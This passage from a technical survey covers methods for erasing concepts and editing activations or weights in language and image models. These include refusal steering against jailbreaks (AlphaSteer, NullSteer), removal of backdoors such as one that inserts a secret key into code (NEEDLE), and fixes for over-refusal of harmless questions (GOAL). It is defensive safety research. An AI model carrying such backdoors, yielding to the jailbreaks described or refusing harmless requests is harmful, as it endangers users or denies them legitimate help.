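Holstege and colleagues varied this correlation in a set of biographies, where the task was to recognise professors and the concept to erase was gender. In the most skewed training set, 90 per cent of the professors were men and 90 per cent of the others were women. LEACE kept only 7 per cent of the squared length of the task covariance and orthogonal deletion kept 0.1 per cent, while SPLICE kept all of it by design. They then refitted a regularised classifier and tested it on biographies in which profession and gender were unrelated. As the skew in the training data increased, SPLICE began to outperform the other two methods. When the regularisation was very weak, the differences disappeared, as the theorem predicts.

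With all 28 professions and the natural mix of genders, SPLICE had almost no advantage over LEACE. Accuracy without refitting was 81.31 per cent before any edit, 78.35 after orthogonal deletion, 81.07 after LEACE and 81.11 after SPLICE.

Holstege and colleagues tested projections on Llama models. A model may continue a sentence with "he" or "she" because of a stereotype, as with "plumber" and "nurse", or because of a word's meaning, as with "waiter" and "waitress". They wanted to erase the stereotype and keep the meaning. They applied each projection to the last layer, without refitting, and estimated how much a one-unit rise in the stereotype or meaning score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

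All three edits reduced the stereotype factor from 3.6–4.0 to 0.79–0.88, slightly past neutral. The meaning factor varied much more.

| Model | No edit | Orthogonal deletion | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept the most influence in every model, but the factor rose by more than half in both Llama 2 models and fell by 29 per cent in Llama 3. Preserving the covariance with a label therefore does not guarantee that the behaviour stays the same. For a safety edit, a large rise could be as unwelcome as a fall. If the protected behaviour were refusal, for example, the model might start to refuse harmless requests.

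Editing several layers made the result less predictable. In Llama 2 7B, the factor for meaning was 37.94 after edits to the last three layers, 15.09 after edits to the last five and 78.17 after edits to the last nine. In another test, where the model had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to, SPLICE's accuracy fell as more layers were edited. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the task label, which could be any of 40 professions, may have imposed too many constraints. They have no theory of when preserving the task covariance will help, and they report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

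### Steering as a special case of erasure

Researchers who steer language models often delete the difference in means by orthogonal projection, without calculating a covariance matrix. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that this is exactly LEACE when the activations have an average of zero and are already white. With μ = 0 and Σ = I, the LEACE formula reduces to

x′ = x − c(c · x) / (c · c)

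Activations in real models seldom satisfy either condition, so ordinary projection usually changes them more than linear guardedness requires. LEACE can replace ordinary projection without slowing the model, because engineers can merge the whole edit, including its constant term, into a layer's weights and biases.

MidSteer extends the formula to replace one concept with another. If c₁ is the covariance with the unwanted concept and c₂ the covariance with its replacement, then

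x′ = x + (c₂ − c₁) · c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁)

The fraction measures how much of the unwanted concept is present, and the edit substitutes the same amount of the replacement. Setting c₂ to zero gives LEACE.

A common alternative is to subtract twice the component along the concept, which reverses its sign. However, this swaps the concepts in both directions. When Gaintseva and colleagues used this reversal to make an image generator draw motorcycles instead of horses, the images it produced for motorcycle requests also changed. The score for how well those images matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9 with ordinary steering and to 53.3 with a version of LEACE, but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer.

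They also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. The table gives results for edits at three times the basic strength.

| Edit | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Ordinary steering | 0.369 | 0.102 | 8.45 |
| LEACE with reversed sign | 0.344 | 0.117 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.309 | 0.117 | 8.50 |

At five times the basic strength, MidSteer lowered toxicity further, to 0.281, and the score for unrelated concepts was 8.48. With ordinary steering at that strength, toxicity rose slightly and the score for unrelated concepts fell to 3.11. These edits go well beyond deletion, so they are only indirect evidence about erasing a concept, but they suggest that accounting for covariance limits the damage from a strong edit. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated Σ from 50,000 samples and the covariance with each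 concept from 1,000.

### Double projections

While SPLICE protects a covariance with a label, *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) protects a list of specific vectors by editing the weights that take them as input. The paper works with image generators, where each concept has a vector computed from its name, such as "church" or "golf ball".

The method starts by choosing a replacement for the target's vector v. It projects v onto the space spanned by the vectors of some safe concepts, which gives the closest safe vector, v*. The second projection finds n, the part of v that lies outside the space spanned by the preserved concepts. The edited weight matrix is

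W′ = W + W(v* − v)nᵀ / (n · n)

For the target, n · v equals n · n, so W′v = Wv* and the edited layer gives the target the output that the original layer gave its safe replacement. For any preserved vector u, n · u is zero, so W′u = Wu and the output is unchanged. With one preserved direction and a replacement of zero, this edit is the oblique projection derived earlier, applied to the layer's input. It has the same weakness, since n shrinks and the edit grows as v approaches the preserved space.

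Zhang and colleagues compared their method, double projections, with the earlier Unified Concept Editing, which balances erasure and preservation by least squares and so guarantees neither. They erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and checked the generated images with an image classifier. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, average recognition of the erased object fell from 85.9 per cent to 0.8 per cent with double projections and to 7.8 per cent with the earlier method. Recognition of the other nine objects fell by 2.4 points with double projections and 6.7 points with the earlier method. On a newer model, FLUX, the erased object was still recognisable in 1.0 per cent of images with double projections and 23.9 per cent with the earlier method, while recognition of the other objects fell by 0.6 and 2.2 points. The edits took a few seconds.

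The remaining losses are consistent with the guarantee that preserved vectors do not change, because Stable Diffusion adds a position vector to each concept vector and the weights are applied to the sum. For a preserved vector u and a position vector p, the edit leaves u unchanged but can still alter u + p. The text encoder's attention layers also mix the vectors of different words. On FLUX, Zhang and colleagues avoided the position vectors by editing the embedding layer, before the model adds them.

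The list of preserved concepts cannot grow indefinitely either, because once their vectors span the whole space, n is zero and no edit is possible. Zhang and colleagues suggest preserving only the k strongest directions of the set, found by singular value decomposition. The change to any preserved vector is then at most the largest omitted singular value times a constant that depends on the size of the edit. The same limit applies to protecting a language model's response to harmless prompts, because the activations those prompts produce vary in far more directions than a short list of named concepts does.

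## Limiting an edit to protect other inputs and behaviours

Engineers can record activations for a large sample of harmless prompts and allow only edits that leave those activations unchanged, instead of listing directions to protect. They can place similar limits on a weight matrix's output or on training updates. These limits protect only what the sample or list covers, and they usually leave a little of what the edit was meant to remove.

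### Null-space constraints

Ordinary steering adds the same refusal vector r to every activation. AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, instead computes the added vector from the activation h:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength, and Δ is the learned matrix. Δh should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to r for malicious ones.

The activations at the last token of each harmless prompt form the columns of a matrix H_b. The edit Δ leaves all of these activations unchanged if ΔH_b = 0, which requires every row of Δ to be orthogonal to every column of H_b. The vectors orthogonal to every column form the left null space of H_b.

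An eigendecomposition of H_bH_bᵀ finds that space. For an eigenvector u of length 1, the eigenvalue equals ‖H_bᵀu‖², the sum of the squared readings of all the harmless activations along u. A zero eigenvalue therefore means that no prompt in the sample uses the direction u. If the columns of Û are the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues, then

P = ÛÛᵀ and Δ = Δ̃P

satisfy ΔH_b = 0 whatever the matrix Δ̃ contains.

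The second step chooses Δ̃ using malicious prompts. With their activations as the columns of H_m, and a matrix R whose columns are all copies of r, AlphaSteer minimises

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖²

The first term rewards an edit that produces r for malicious prompts, and the second penalises large edits. The solution has a closed form, in which ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse:

Δ̃ = RH_mᵀP (PH_mH_mᵀP + αP)⁺

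Fitting the edit to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took 90 seconds, while using the same amount of data to train the model to refuse took 20 minutes. When the model runs, the edit adds one matrix multiplication at each edited layer.

Suppose activations have three entries, and the third is zero for every harmless prompt in the sample. P then keeps only the third entry. If the only malicious activation available for fitting is (1, 1, 2) and α is negligible, Δ multiplies r by half the third entry.

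| Input | Activation | Vector added when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt from the fitting data | (1, 1, 2) | r |
| Ordinary harmless prompt | (3, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Unusual harmless prompt | (3, 1, 0.5) | 0.25r |
| Malicious prompt that resembles harmless ones | (2, 2, 0) | 0 |
| Prompt with a negative third entry | (1, 1, −2) | −r |

The edit responds to anything absent from the harmless sample, whether or not it is harmful. It pushes an unusual harmless prompt towards refusal, but has no effect on a malicious prompt whose activation lies within the harmless plane. Because the map is linear, it pushes activations on the opposite side of the plane away from refusal.

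### AlphaSteer's safety and utility

Sheng and colleagues fitted their method on about 14,000 harmless prompts and 2,000 malicious ones, then tested it against seven jailbreak methods absent from that data. They applied each jailbreak to 100 harmful questions, and GPT-4o judged whether the model refused. The utility score averages four measures: willingness to answer safe questions that sound dangerous (XSTest), the quality of general answers compared with the original model's, and accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

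| Model | Attacks refused: no edit | Constant r | AlphaSteer | Utility: no edit | Constant r | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.4% | 100% | 92.7% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

(The Llama averages for no edit and AlphaSteer come from the seven individual scores, which do not match the printed averages of 48.0 and 91.9.)

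AlphaSteer scored a few points lower on safety than the constant vector but kept nearly all of the model's utility. Gemma solved 79 per cent of the GSM8K problems both before the edit and with AlphaSteer, but none with the constant vector. Each mathematics test had only 100 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little.

A simpler way to spare harmless prompts is to add r only when an activation crosses a threshold. With CAST, an earlier method that does this, all three models scored zero on both mathematics tests because the activations for mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold. With AlphaSteer, Llama still solved 84 per cent of the GSM8K problems after the team removed all mathematics from the harmless sample, evidently because other harmless prompts use most of the same directions as mathematics problems.

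For some attacks, the edit became effective over a narrow range of its strength, λ. One version of FlipAttack, which disguises a request by flipping its characters or words, failed 2 per cent of the time against Llama at λ = 0.4, 49 per cent at 0.45 and 99 per cent at the default of 0.5. When an attacker with full access to the edit optimised the prompt for 200 steps, the model refused 95.5 per cent of the attacks, compared with 79.5 per cent with the constant vector and 57.5 per cent with no edit. These tests cover models of one to nine billion parameters, and Sheng and colleagues leave open whether the method works on larger models or on models that reason at length before answering.

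### Choosing the eigenvalue cutoff

Real activations seldom give eigenvalues of exactly zero. Llama's layers have 4,096 dimensions, and 14,000 harmless activations vary at least slightly along almost all of them. A strict null space could contain only the zero vector, which would force Δ to be zero. AlphaSteer therefore treats a fixed share of the eigenvalues, starting with the smallest, as zero. The default share of 0.6 lets the edit use about 2,458 directions and protects the other 1,638.

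| Share of directions open to the edit | Attacks refused | Utility | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.4% | 67.1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 81.8% | 67.4 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 92.4% | 67.3 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 92.7% | 67.3 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 97.9% | 63.4 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 98.8% | 42.1 | 33% |

In these tests on Llama, any share between 0.3 and 0.6 gave nearly the same result. Raising the share from 0.9 to 0.99 improved safety by less than one point and reduced utility by 21 points.

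Even when an eigenvalue is small, the side effect can be large, because the fitted matrix can magnify what remains of a harmless activation. If the malicious activation in the example were (1, 1, 0.2), Δ would have to multiply the third entry by 5, and the harmless activation (3, 1, 0.5) would receive 2.5r. The penalty α limits this magnification but also weakens the push on malicious prompts.

To check whether the harmless sample was broad enough, Sheng and colleagues measured what share of the squared length of new harmless activations lay inside the protected subspace. The share averaged 0.959 to 0.993 across layers. An activation with a share of 0.959 still has a component outside the subspace that is about 20 per cent as long as the activation itself, so the high utility scores also depend on the edit responding weakly to that component.

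Reducing the sample to 3,000 harmless prompts lowered the utility score from 67.3 to 52.9. The largest loss was on XSTest, where the share of safe questions that the model answered fell from 91.2 to 58 per cent. One reason is that 3,000 activations cannot span 4,096 dimensions, so at least 1,096 eigenvalues are exactly zero. With 1,000 prompts, at least 3,096 are zero. The method opens only 2,458 directions, so it cannot use the eigenvalues to choose the safest among those with a value of zero. The model refused 99.7 per cent of attacks with the 1,000-prompt sample, which would look like an improvement if only safety were measured. A sound sample needs several times as many prompts as the layer has dimensions, and a coverage check on prompts from other sources.

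*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same constraint to models that accept images. Its method, NullSteer, takes its protected activations from harmless image-text pairs. When attackers could alter an image without limit, 7.32 per cent of attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded against NullSteer, compared with 9.09 per cent against ASTRA, another steering defence. On Qwen2-VL, with smaller alterations, the rates were 4.55 and 5.00 per cent. These differences are small for a test with 110 prompts. The team reports that performance on general benchmarks stayed comparable to the original model's.

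NullSteer also adds a term to the fit that is meant to suppress directions associated with jailbreaks. As printed, the term has the wrong sign for this and makes the added vector resemble those directions, so it is hard to tell what it contributes to the results.

### Protecting features coupled to the target

When an edit could damage a few identifiable features, engineers can protect those features directly. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this while removing nudity or violence from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. It trains a sparse autoencoder on one layer and selects as "sensitive" the features that are more active on explicit prompts than on matched harmless ones.

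To find what else the erasure would disturb, they subtract the sensitive features from the activation and run the result through the encoder again. The other features whose strengths change most are the "coupled" ones, and these become the protected set. If zᵢ is the strength of sensitive feature i, wᵢ is its direction, and the columns of Q are an orthonormal basis for the coupled features' directions, the edit is

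d = Σ zᵢwᵢ, d* = (I − QQᵀ)d, h′ = h − λd*

Subtracting d* cannot change any reading along a protected direction, but it removes less of the target than subtracting d would. Take the earlier two-dimensional example, with feature A along (1, 0) as the target and feature B along (0.6, 0.8) as the protected feature. When A alone is active at strength 1, d is (1, 0) and d* is (0.64, −0.48). Subtracting d* once leaves (0.36, 0.48), so 36 per cent of A's reading remains. Removing all of it requires λ = 1/0.64, or about 1.56, which leaves (0, 0.75). B's reading stays at 0.6 throughout, even though B is inactive, because the edit preserves interference as well as genuine signals.

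Full removal requires λ = 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of the target's squared length inside the protected subspace. Shi, Wu and colleagues chose λ = 3 by comparing images, because smaller values left explicit content and larger ones began to change the rest of the picture. A λ of 3 would remove the target exactly if s were 2/3.

The table shows the results for nudity. CLIP score measures how well images match their captions, and FID measures how far the edited model's images have shifted from the original model's.

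| Edit | Nudity detections | CLIP score | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| Direct suppression of sensitive features | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |
| OrthoEraser | 5 | 31.33 | 1.15 |

On these figures, protecting the coupled features had no drawback and even improved the erasure. However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of the projection, because the scores for direct suppression are identical to those listed for an earlier method, SNCE, which may differ from OrthoEraser in other ways. OrthoEraser was also less thorough against prompts designed to recover erased content. The success rate fell from 98.7 to 34.6 per cent for one set of these prompts, P4D, and from 83.1 to 2.7 per cent for another, Ring-A-Bell. For violence, OrthoEraser reduced the detection rate from 40.1 to 15.6 per cent, while a rival method, RECE, reduced it to 14.2 per cent.

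The method treats as benign any feature that the first step does not mark as sensitive. If that step misses a harmful feature, the feature is likely to be closely coupled to the other harmful ones, and the method would then select it for protection.

### Removing a backdoor while keeping refusal

NEEDLE, a backdoor removal method by Kim and colleagues, deletes only the backdoor direction. It uses a subspace of four refusal directions to identify what the edit must preserve.

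Let b be the backdoor direction and let the columns of R be the four refusal directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. For a matrix W through which a layer writes its output, the edited matrix W′ has to satisfy

bᵀW′ = 0 and RᵀW′ = RᵀW

so that it writes nothing along b and exactly what it wrote before along the refusal directions. The smallest change that achieves this is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / (u · u), where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

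The vector u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace. This edit preserves the readings along a protected direction, whereas the oblique projection in the previous section left activations along that direction unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, deleting A changes B's activation from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.25). The reading along B is still 1, but a later layer that reads along another direction will receive a different value. Like the oblique projection, this edit grows as the target approaches the protected directions, which is why backdoors that trigger refusals were the hardest to remove.

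Kim and colleagues estimate the refusal directions by contrasting refusals of harmful prompts with compliant answers to them. Because both sides involve harmful prompts, the estimate should reflect the prompts' harmfulness less than one based on the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. The first direction comes from the mean difference, and the other three capture the largest remaining variation among individual pairs.

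NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order because edits to earlier layers change the inputs to later ones. After editing each layer, it measures how far the refusal readings have drifted and fits a correction to the feed-forward block's output matrix. The correction restores the readings as closely as possible without writing anything along b.

| Average over six attacks | Attack success, before → after | Relative loss of capability | Change in harmful responses |
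|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.5% → 1.7% | 0.48% | +3.95 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1% → 5.0% | 0.72% | −3.74 points |

Qwen's safety improvement comes from a single attack, for which harmful responses fell by 28.52 points; across the other five, they rose by an average of 1.2 points. Fine-tuning on normal answers to prompts that contain the trigger, which requires the same knowledge of the trigger as NEEDLE, left average attack success at about 29 per cent on both models. It failed most clearly on a backdoor that inserted a secret key into computer code, where attacks still succeeded 84 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with zero after NEEDLE.

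With the insult backdoor on Gemma, editing all 34 layers eliminated the backdoor and protected refusal more fully, limiting the rise in harmful responses to 2.08 points instead of 5.83. However, it also increased the loss of capability from 0.21 to 4.05 per cent.

### Keeping refusal fixed during fine-tuning

A company that adapts a model to a new task wants to change the model's behaviour on that task without changing its refusal behaviour. *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* proposes a method for this called SAGE. It first estimates a refusal subspace, then learns sparse edits that either add to the model's activations or rescale them. Learned gates control the edits, and a constraint keeps every edit orthogonal to the refusal subspace.

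If the columns of R are an orthonormal basis for the refusal subspace, replacing an edit e with (I − RRᵀ)e leaves the activation's refusal components, Rᵀh, unchanged at the edited layer. Rescaling edits need this constraint as much as additive ones, because rescaling can create a component along a protected direction.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on the new tasks and on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro remained competitive with standard lightweight fine-tuning. Attacks from three collections of harmful requests succeeded less often than after standard fine-tuning or after the same kind of activation editing without the constraint. The comparison with unconstrained editing is more informative because it separates the effect of the constraint from that of editing activations instead of weights. *Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation*, a second account of the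 method, explains that it edits activations because research has located refusal in a few activation directions, while most safety interventions alter weights or steer the model after training.

The constraint keeps refusal readings unchanged only where the edits act. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that later layers can still turn an orthogonal change into a change in refusal. SAGE does not need a subspace used only for safety, and Ponkshe and colleagues failed to find such a subspace. If a new task also uses the refusal directions, the constraint makes that task harder to learn.

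### Protecting abilities during safety training

Safety training can make a model less truthful or less able to follow instructions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* protects these abilities in the space of parameter gradients, which has one dimension for each weight that training can change. A small weight update δ changes the loss on a reference task by approximately g · δ, where g is the gradient of that loss, so an update orthogonal to g leaves the loss unchanged to first order.

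The method computes one gradient for each ability to be protected and builds an orthonormal basis U from them. It then replaces each safety gradient with

g̃ = g_safe − U(Uᵀg_safe)

Among all directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, −g̃ lowers the safety loss fastest.

The first-order condition holds only for small steps. Suppose a model has two weights and its reference loss is ½(θ₁² + θ₂²). At (1, 0) the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is (1, 0). With a safety gradient of (−1, −1) and a step size of 0.1, an ordinary update moves the weights to (1.1, 0.1) and raises the reference loss to 0.61. The projected update moves them to (1, 0.1), where the loss is 0.505. But taking the same projected step ten times moves them to (1, 1), where the loss is 1, double its starting value. The reference gradients therefore need to be recalculated regularly.

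The experiments used 200 helpful answers and 200 truthful ones as references. The table covers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. StrongReject measures safety on harmful requests, SimpleQA factual accuracy, IFEval instruction following, and AdvGLUE robustness to misleading changes in wording.

| Training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.83 | 3.33 | 64.33 | 77.55 |
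| Example answers | 90.48 | 0.79 | 57.30 | 69.48 |
| Example answers, projected | 87.37 | 3.61 | 63.03 | 69.72 |
| Preference pairs | 63.60 | 1.57 | 63.22 | 74.60 |
| Preference pairs, projected | 72.64 | 3.35 | 63.40 | 74.05 |

With training on example answers, the projection restored factual accuracy and most of the instruction following but lowered safety by 3 points. With preference pairs, safety improved as well. Robustness, which neither set of references represented, did not recover in either case. The same pattern appeared when preference training used only one reference. Truthful examples raised SimpleQA to 3.17, while helpful examples raised it only to 1.94. When the reference gradients were computed only once, at the start of training, SimpleQA was 1.50, no better than without projection.

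These individual scores are more informative than the paper's headline average. Projected training on example answers has an average gain of 39 per cent across ten benchmarks, but 26 of those 39 points come from one safety benchmark, WildChat, on which the original model scored very low. The projection increased the time for training on example answers from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in general training data, the usual remedy, took 4 hours 5 minutes.

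*SafeGrad* (2025) protects a model's safety training when a company lets customers fine-tune the model. If the customer's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, *SafeGrad* removes the part that opposes it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, which protects the model's other abilities during safety training, applies its projection whether or not the gradients conflict, so it also discards changes that would have improved those abilities.

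### Correcting refusals of harmless requests

Safety training can also teach a model to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, even when the training data include correct answers to such questions. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to interactions between gradients. Refusals of harmful requests are repetitive, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. These gradients are also more similar to the gradient for refusing a harmless but alarming question than to the gradient for answering it.

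They measure a model's preference for refusing a question by the margin m, the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer. If g_refuse and g_answer are the gradients of the losses for those two responses, and ḡ is the average gradient from harmful examples, an update of size η on the harmful examples changes the margin by approximately

η (g_refuse − g_answer) · ḡ

This is positive when ḡ aligns more closely with refusing than with answering. In that case, learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless one.

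GOAL computes a gradient for each harmful example and uses a singular value decomposition to find the ten strongest directions. It then removes those directions from the gradients of harmless but alarming examples. To first order, learning to answer alarming questions therefore does not change what the model learns along the main refusal directions. GOAL leaves the gradients of harmful and ordinary harmless examples unchanged, so the harmful examples can still push the model towards refusing harmless questions. A second training objective separates the final-layer activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless but alarming ones.

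The training set had only 500 examples, 100 of them harmless but alarming. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the projection alone and with the full method. Compliance is the share of questions answered in OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless but alarming prompts. Safety is the score on four combined sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Compliance: ordinary | Projection | Full GOAL | Safety: ordinary | Projection | Full GOAL |
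|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 58.1% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 66.0% | 72.0% | 77.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The projection accounts for more than half of the gain in each model. In Llama-2-13B it lowered safety by one point, which the full method recovered. General ability barely changed, and the largest loss on any of four tests was 0.71 points.

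OR-Bench-Hard also supplied some of the training examples, so OKTest, which was not used in training, is a stricter test. On OKTest, the projection alone raised compliance from 74.7 to 85.3 per cent in Gemma and from 92.3 to 94.0 per cent in Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-13B, compliance stayed at 94.0 per cent with the projection alone and rose to 97.0 per cent when Chen and colleagues added the objective that separates activations.

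## Retraining with targeted noise

Projections and constrained edits don't remove the overlap between features. SONI (selective orthogonalisation via noise injection) tries to reduce it by adding random noise along the target direction during extra training. The noise makes any feature that overlaps the target harder to read, so the network can lower its error by turning that feature towards a right angle with the target. The target should keep its direction and length.

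SONI began as the final project of a part-time course in AI safety, and all its results come from the toy autoencoder in which Elhage and colleagues found the pentagon. Its developers wanted a method that leaves the architecture and loss function unchanged. SONI requires the target's direction but not those of the other features, which are mostly unknown in a language model.

### How much noise to add

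Let v be the target direction before the extra training, scaled to length 1, and let c be the cosine between v and the activation h. SONI replaces h with

h′ = h + f(c) z v

Here z is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and f(c) sets how much of the noise the activation receives. The function f is piecewise linear. It is zero at c = 0, because an activation at right angles to the target needs no correction. It rises on both sides of 0, with one maximum at −1 and another just below 1. It returns to zero at 1, so no noise is added when the target is the only active feature. Two settings control how far the noise-free zones extend around 0 and below 1.

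If the maximum is 1 and both zones are very narrow, f(c) is close to |c| except right beside c = 1. The table shows the results of this simplified version for inputs with one active feature.

| Active feature | Cosine with the target | Share of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour in the pentagon, at 72 degrees | 0.309 | 0.31 |
| Feature two corners away, at 144 degrees | −0.809 | 0.81 |
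| Feature at right angles | 0 | 0 |
| Feature directly opposite | −1 | 1 |

Opposed pairs are an efficient way to store features in this network, but deleting the target from such a pair would also delete its opposite, so the developers set the noise to its maximum in the last row.

In earlier experiments, the strength of noise added in every direction controlled how much superposition the network used. Such noise is not selective. Let Wᵢ be the direction of feature i and Iᵢ its importance, and suppose the readings are positive, so that the ReLU passes them unchanged. Noise with variance σ² in every direction then raises the expected error by σ² Σ Iᵢ‖Wᵢ‖², which penalises the length of every feature. Noise along the target direction v alone raises it by σ² Σ Iᵢ(Wᵢ · v)², which penalises only each feature's component along v.

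The developers also tried multiplying activations by noise and rotating them at random. Adding noise worked about as well and used much less computing power.

### Five features in a plane

The developers start with an ordinary trained autoencoder, pick a feature that overlaps strongly with others, take its column of W as the target direction, and continue training with the noise switched on. Estimating the direction from a difference in means, which would be necessary in a language model, worked equally well.

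They track several quantities during the extra training:

- the largest cosine between the target and any other feature that the network still represents
- the sum of the squared cosines, which measures total overlap
- the error on training and test data
- the cosine between the target's current and original directions
- the length of the target's vector, which would fall towards zero if the feature collapsed

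In the smallest experiment, with five features in two dimensions, the feature vectors initially formed a pentagon. By the end, the largest cosine had fallen almost to zero and the target had kept its length, but the vectors for two of the other four features had shrunk to almost nothing.

This loss was unavoidable because the line perpendicular to the target can hold only two features, one in each direction. The pentagon has two features on each side of the target, at 72 and 144 degrees from it. The noise turns both features on a side towards 90 degrees, so one of them is lost.

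The loss function shows why an opposed pair can share a line while two features pointing the same way cannot. For inputs with exactly one feature active at full strength, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is the error on the active feature, and the second is the interference it causes in the others. Suppose two features have importances of 1 and 0.8, vectors of length 1 and no biases. If they point the same way, each produces a full false reading of the other, and the loss is 1.8. Dropping the less important feature reduces the loss to 0.8. Pointing them in opposite directions reduces it to zero, because the ReLU removes the negative readings. However, when both features are active together, they counteract each other, and at equal strengths the activation is zero.

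The plane could hold four features if one pointed directly opposite the target, an arrangement Elhage's group found at 80 per cent sparsity. SONI's noise discourages this, which accounts for one of the two features this network loses. It loses the other because the remaining features have to be at right angles to the target.

The developers number the features in order of importance, and features 2 and 4 disappeared when feature 3 was the target. If the numbering starts at zero, as it usually does in Python, these were the two least important features apart from the target, so losing them would increase the loss the least.

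The reported rise in error is minimal, but average error is a poor measure of whether a feature has been lost. At 90 per cent sparsity, each feature is absent from nine inputs in ten. A network that ignores a feature and always outputs its average value of 0.05 has a mean squared error on that feature of only 0.031 across all inputs, but 0.29 on the inputs where the feature is present. If the missing feature mattered for safety, the error on those inputs would be the relevant measure.

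The largest cosine can also mislead, because it leaves out features the network no longer represents. It falls whether an overlapping feature disappears or becomes orthogonal to the feature it overlapped. The diagonal of the Gram matrix distinguishes the two outcomes, since a feature that has disappeared has a diagonal entry near zero.

### Larger networks and the choice of settings

The developers repeated the experiment with 20, 400 and 1,600 features. They increased the sparsity with the number of features so that the expected number of active features per input stayed the same. The larger networks needed longer initial training. For the extra training, the same batch size with half the original learning rate and half the original number of steps worked at every size.

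In all three networks, the off-diagonal entries in the target's row and column of the Gram matrix became close to zero, so the target direction was nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal to the others. The larger networks had less overlap to correct because directions in higher dimensions overlap less to begin with. A low final cosine in those networks is therefore weaker evidence for the method than the same cosine in two dimensions. A fairer measure would be the reduction in cosine relative to a network that received the same extra training without noise.

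The method should also be less destructive in wider networks. Reserving one of many dimensions barely increases crowding among the remaining features, so the added crowding should not cause the network to drop any of them.

The noise-free zone around a cosine of zero proved unnecessary. The developers had included it to stop features from oscillating around a right angle, but narrowing it lowered the largest cosine and hardly affected the length of the target's vector, so they set its width to zero. The strength of the noise, σ, mattered more. As σ increased, the largest cosine fell, levelled off and eventually rose again, while the test error rose and the target's vector shortened throughout. They therefore chose the smallest σ at which the largest cosine had levelled off.

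### Is the force purely rotational?

The noise in SONI rotates the feature vectors but also shortens them, so it weakens features as well as changing the angles between them. The developers describe the effect as "purely rotational", but their proof holds for only one part of the gradient, and the noise shortens vectors through another part.

Each feature vector Wᵢ has two roles in this network. It helps to build the activation, h = Wx, and it later reads the feature back from the noisy activation h′. Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to h′, and let δᵢ be its derivative with respect to reading i before the ReLU. The full gradient is then

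∂L/∂Wᵢ = xᵢ g + xᵢ (g · v) z f′(c) ∇c + δᵢ h′

where ∇c = (v − c h/‖h‖)/‖h‖ is the gradient of the cosine with respect to h. The proof covers the middle term, which passes through the noise function. Doubling the length of an activation does not change its cosine with v, so the cosine cannot have a gradient along the activation. *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models* (2026) proves the general result in one line. If R(kw) = R(w) for every positive k, differentiating with respect to k gives w · ∇R(w) = 0.

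The last term comes from the readout and also contains noise. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) showed that, with a squared-error loss, noise of equal size in all directions acts on average mainly as a penalty on the squared derivatives of the network's output with respect to its hidden activations. In the toy autoencoder, those derivatives are the entries of the feature vectors wherever the ReLU is active, so the network can reduce the penalty by shortening the vectors.

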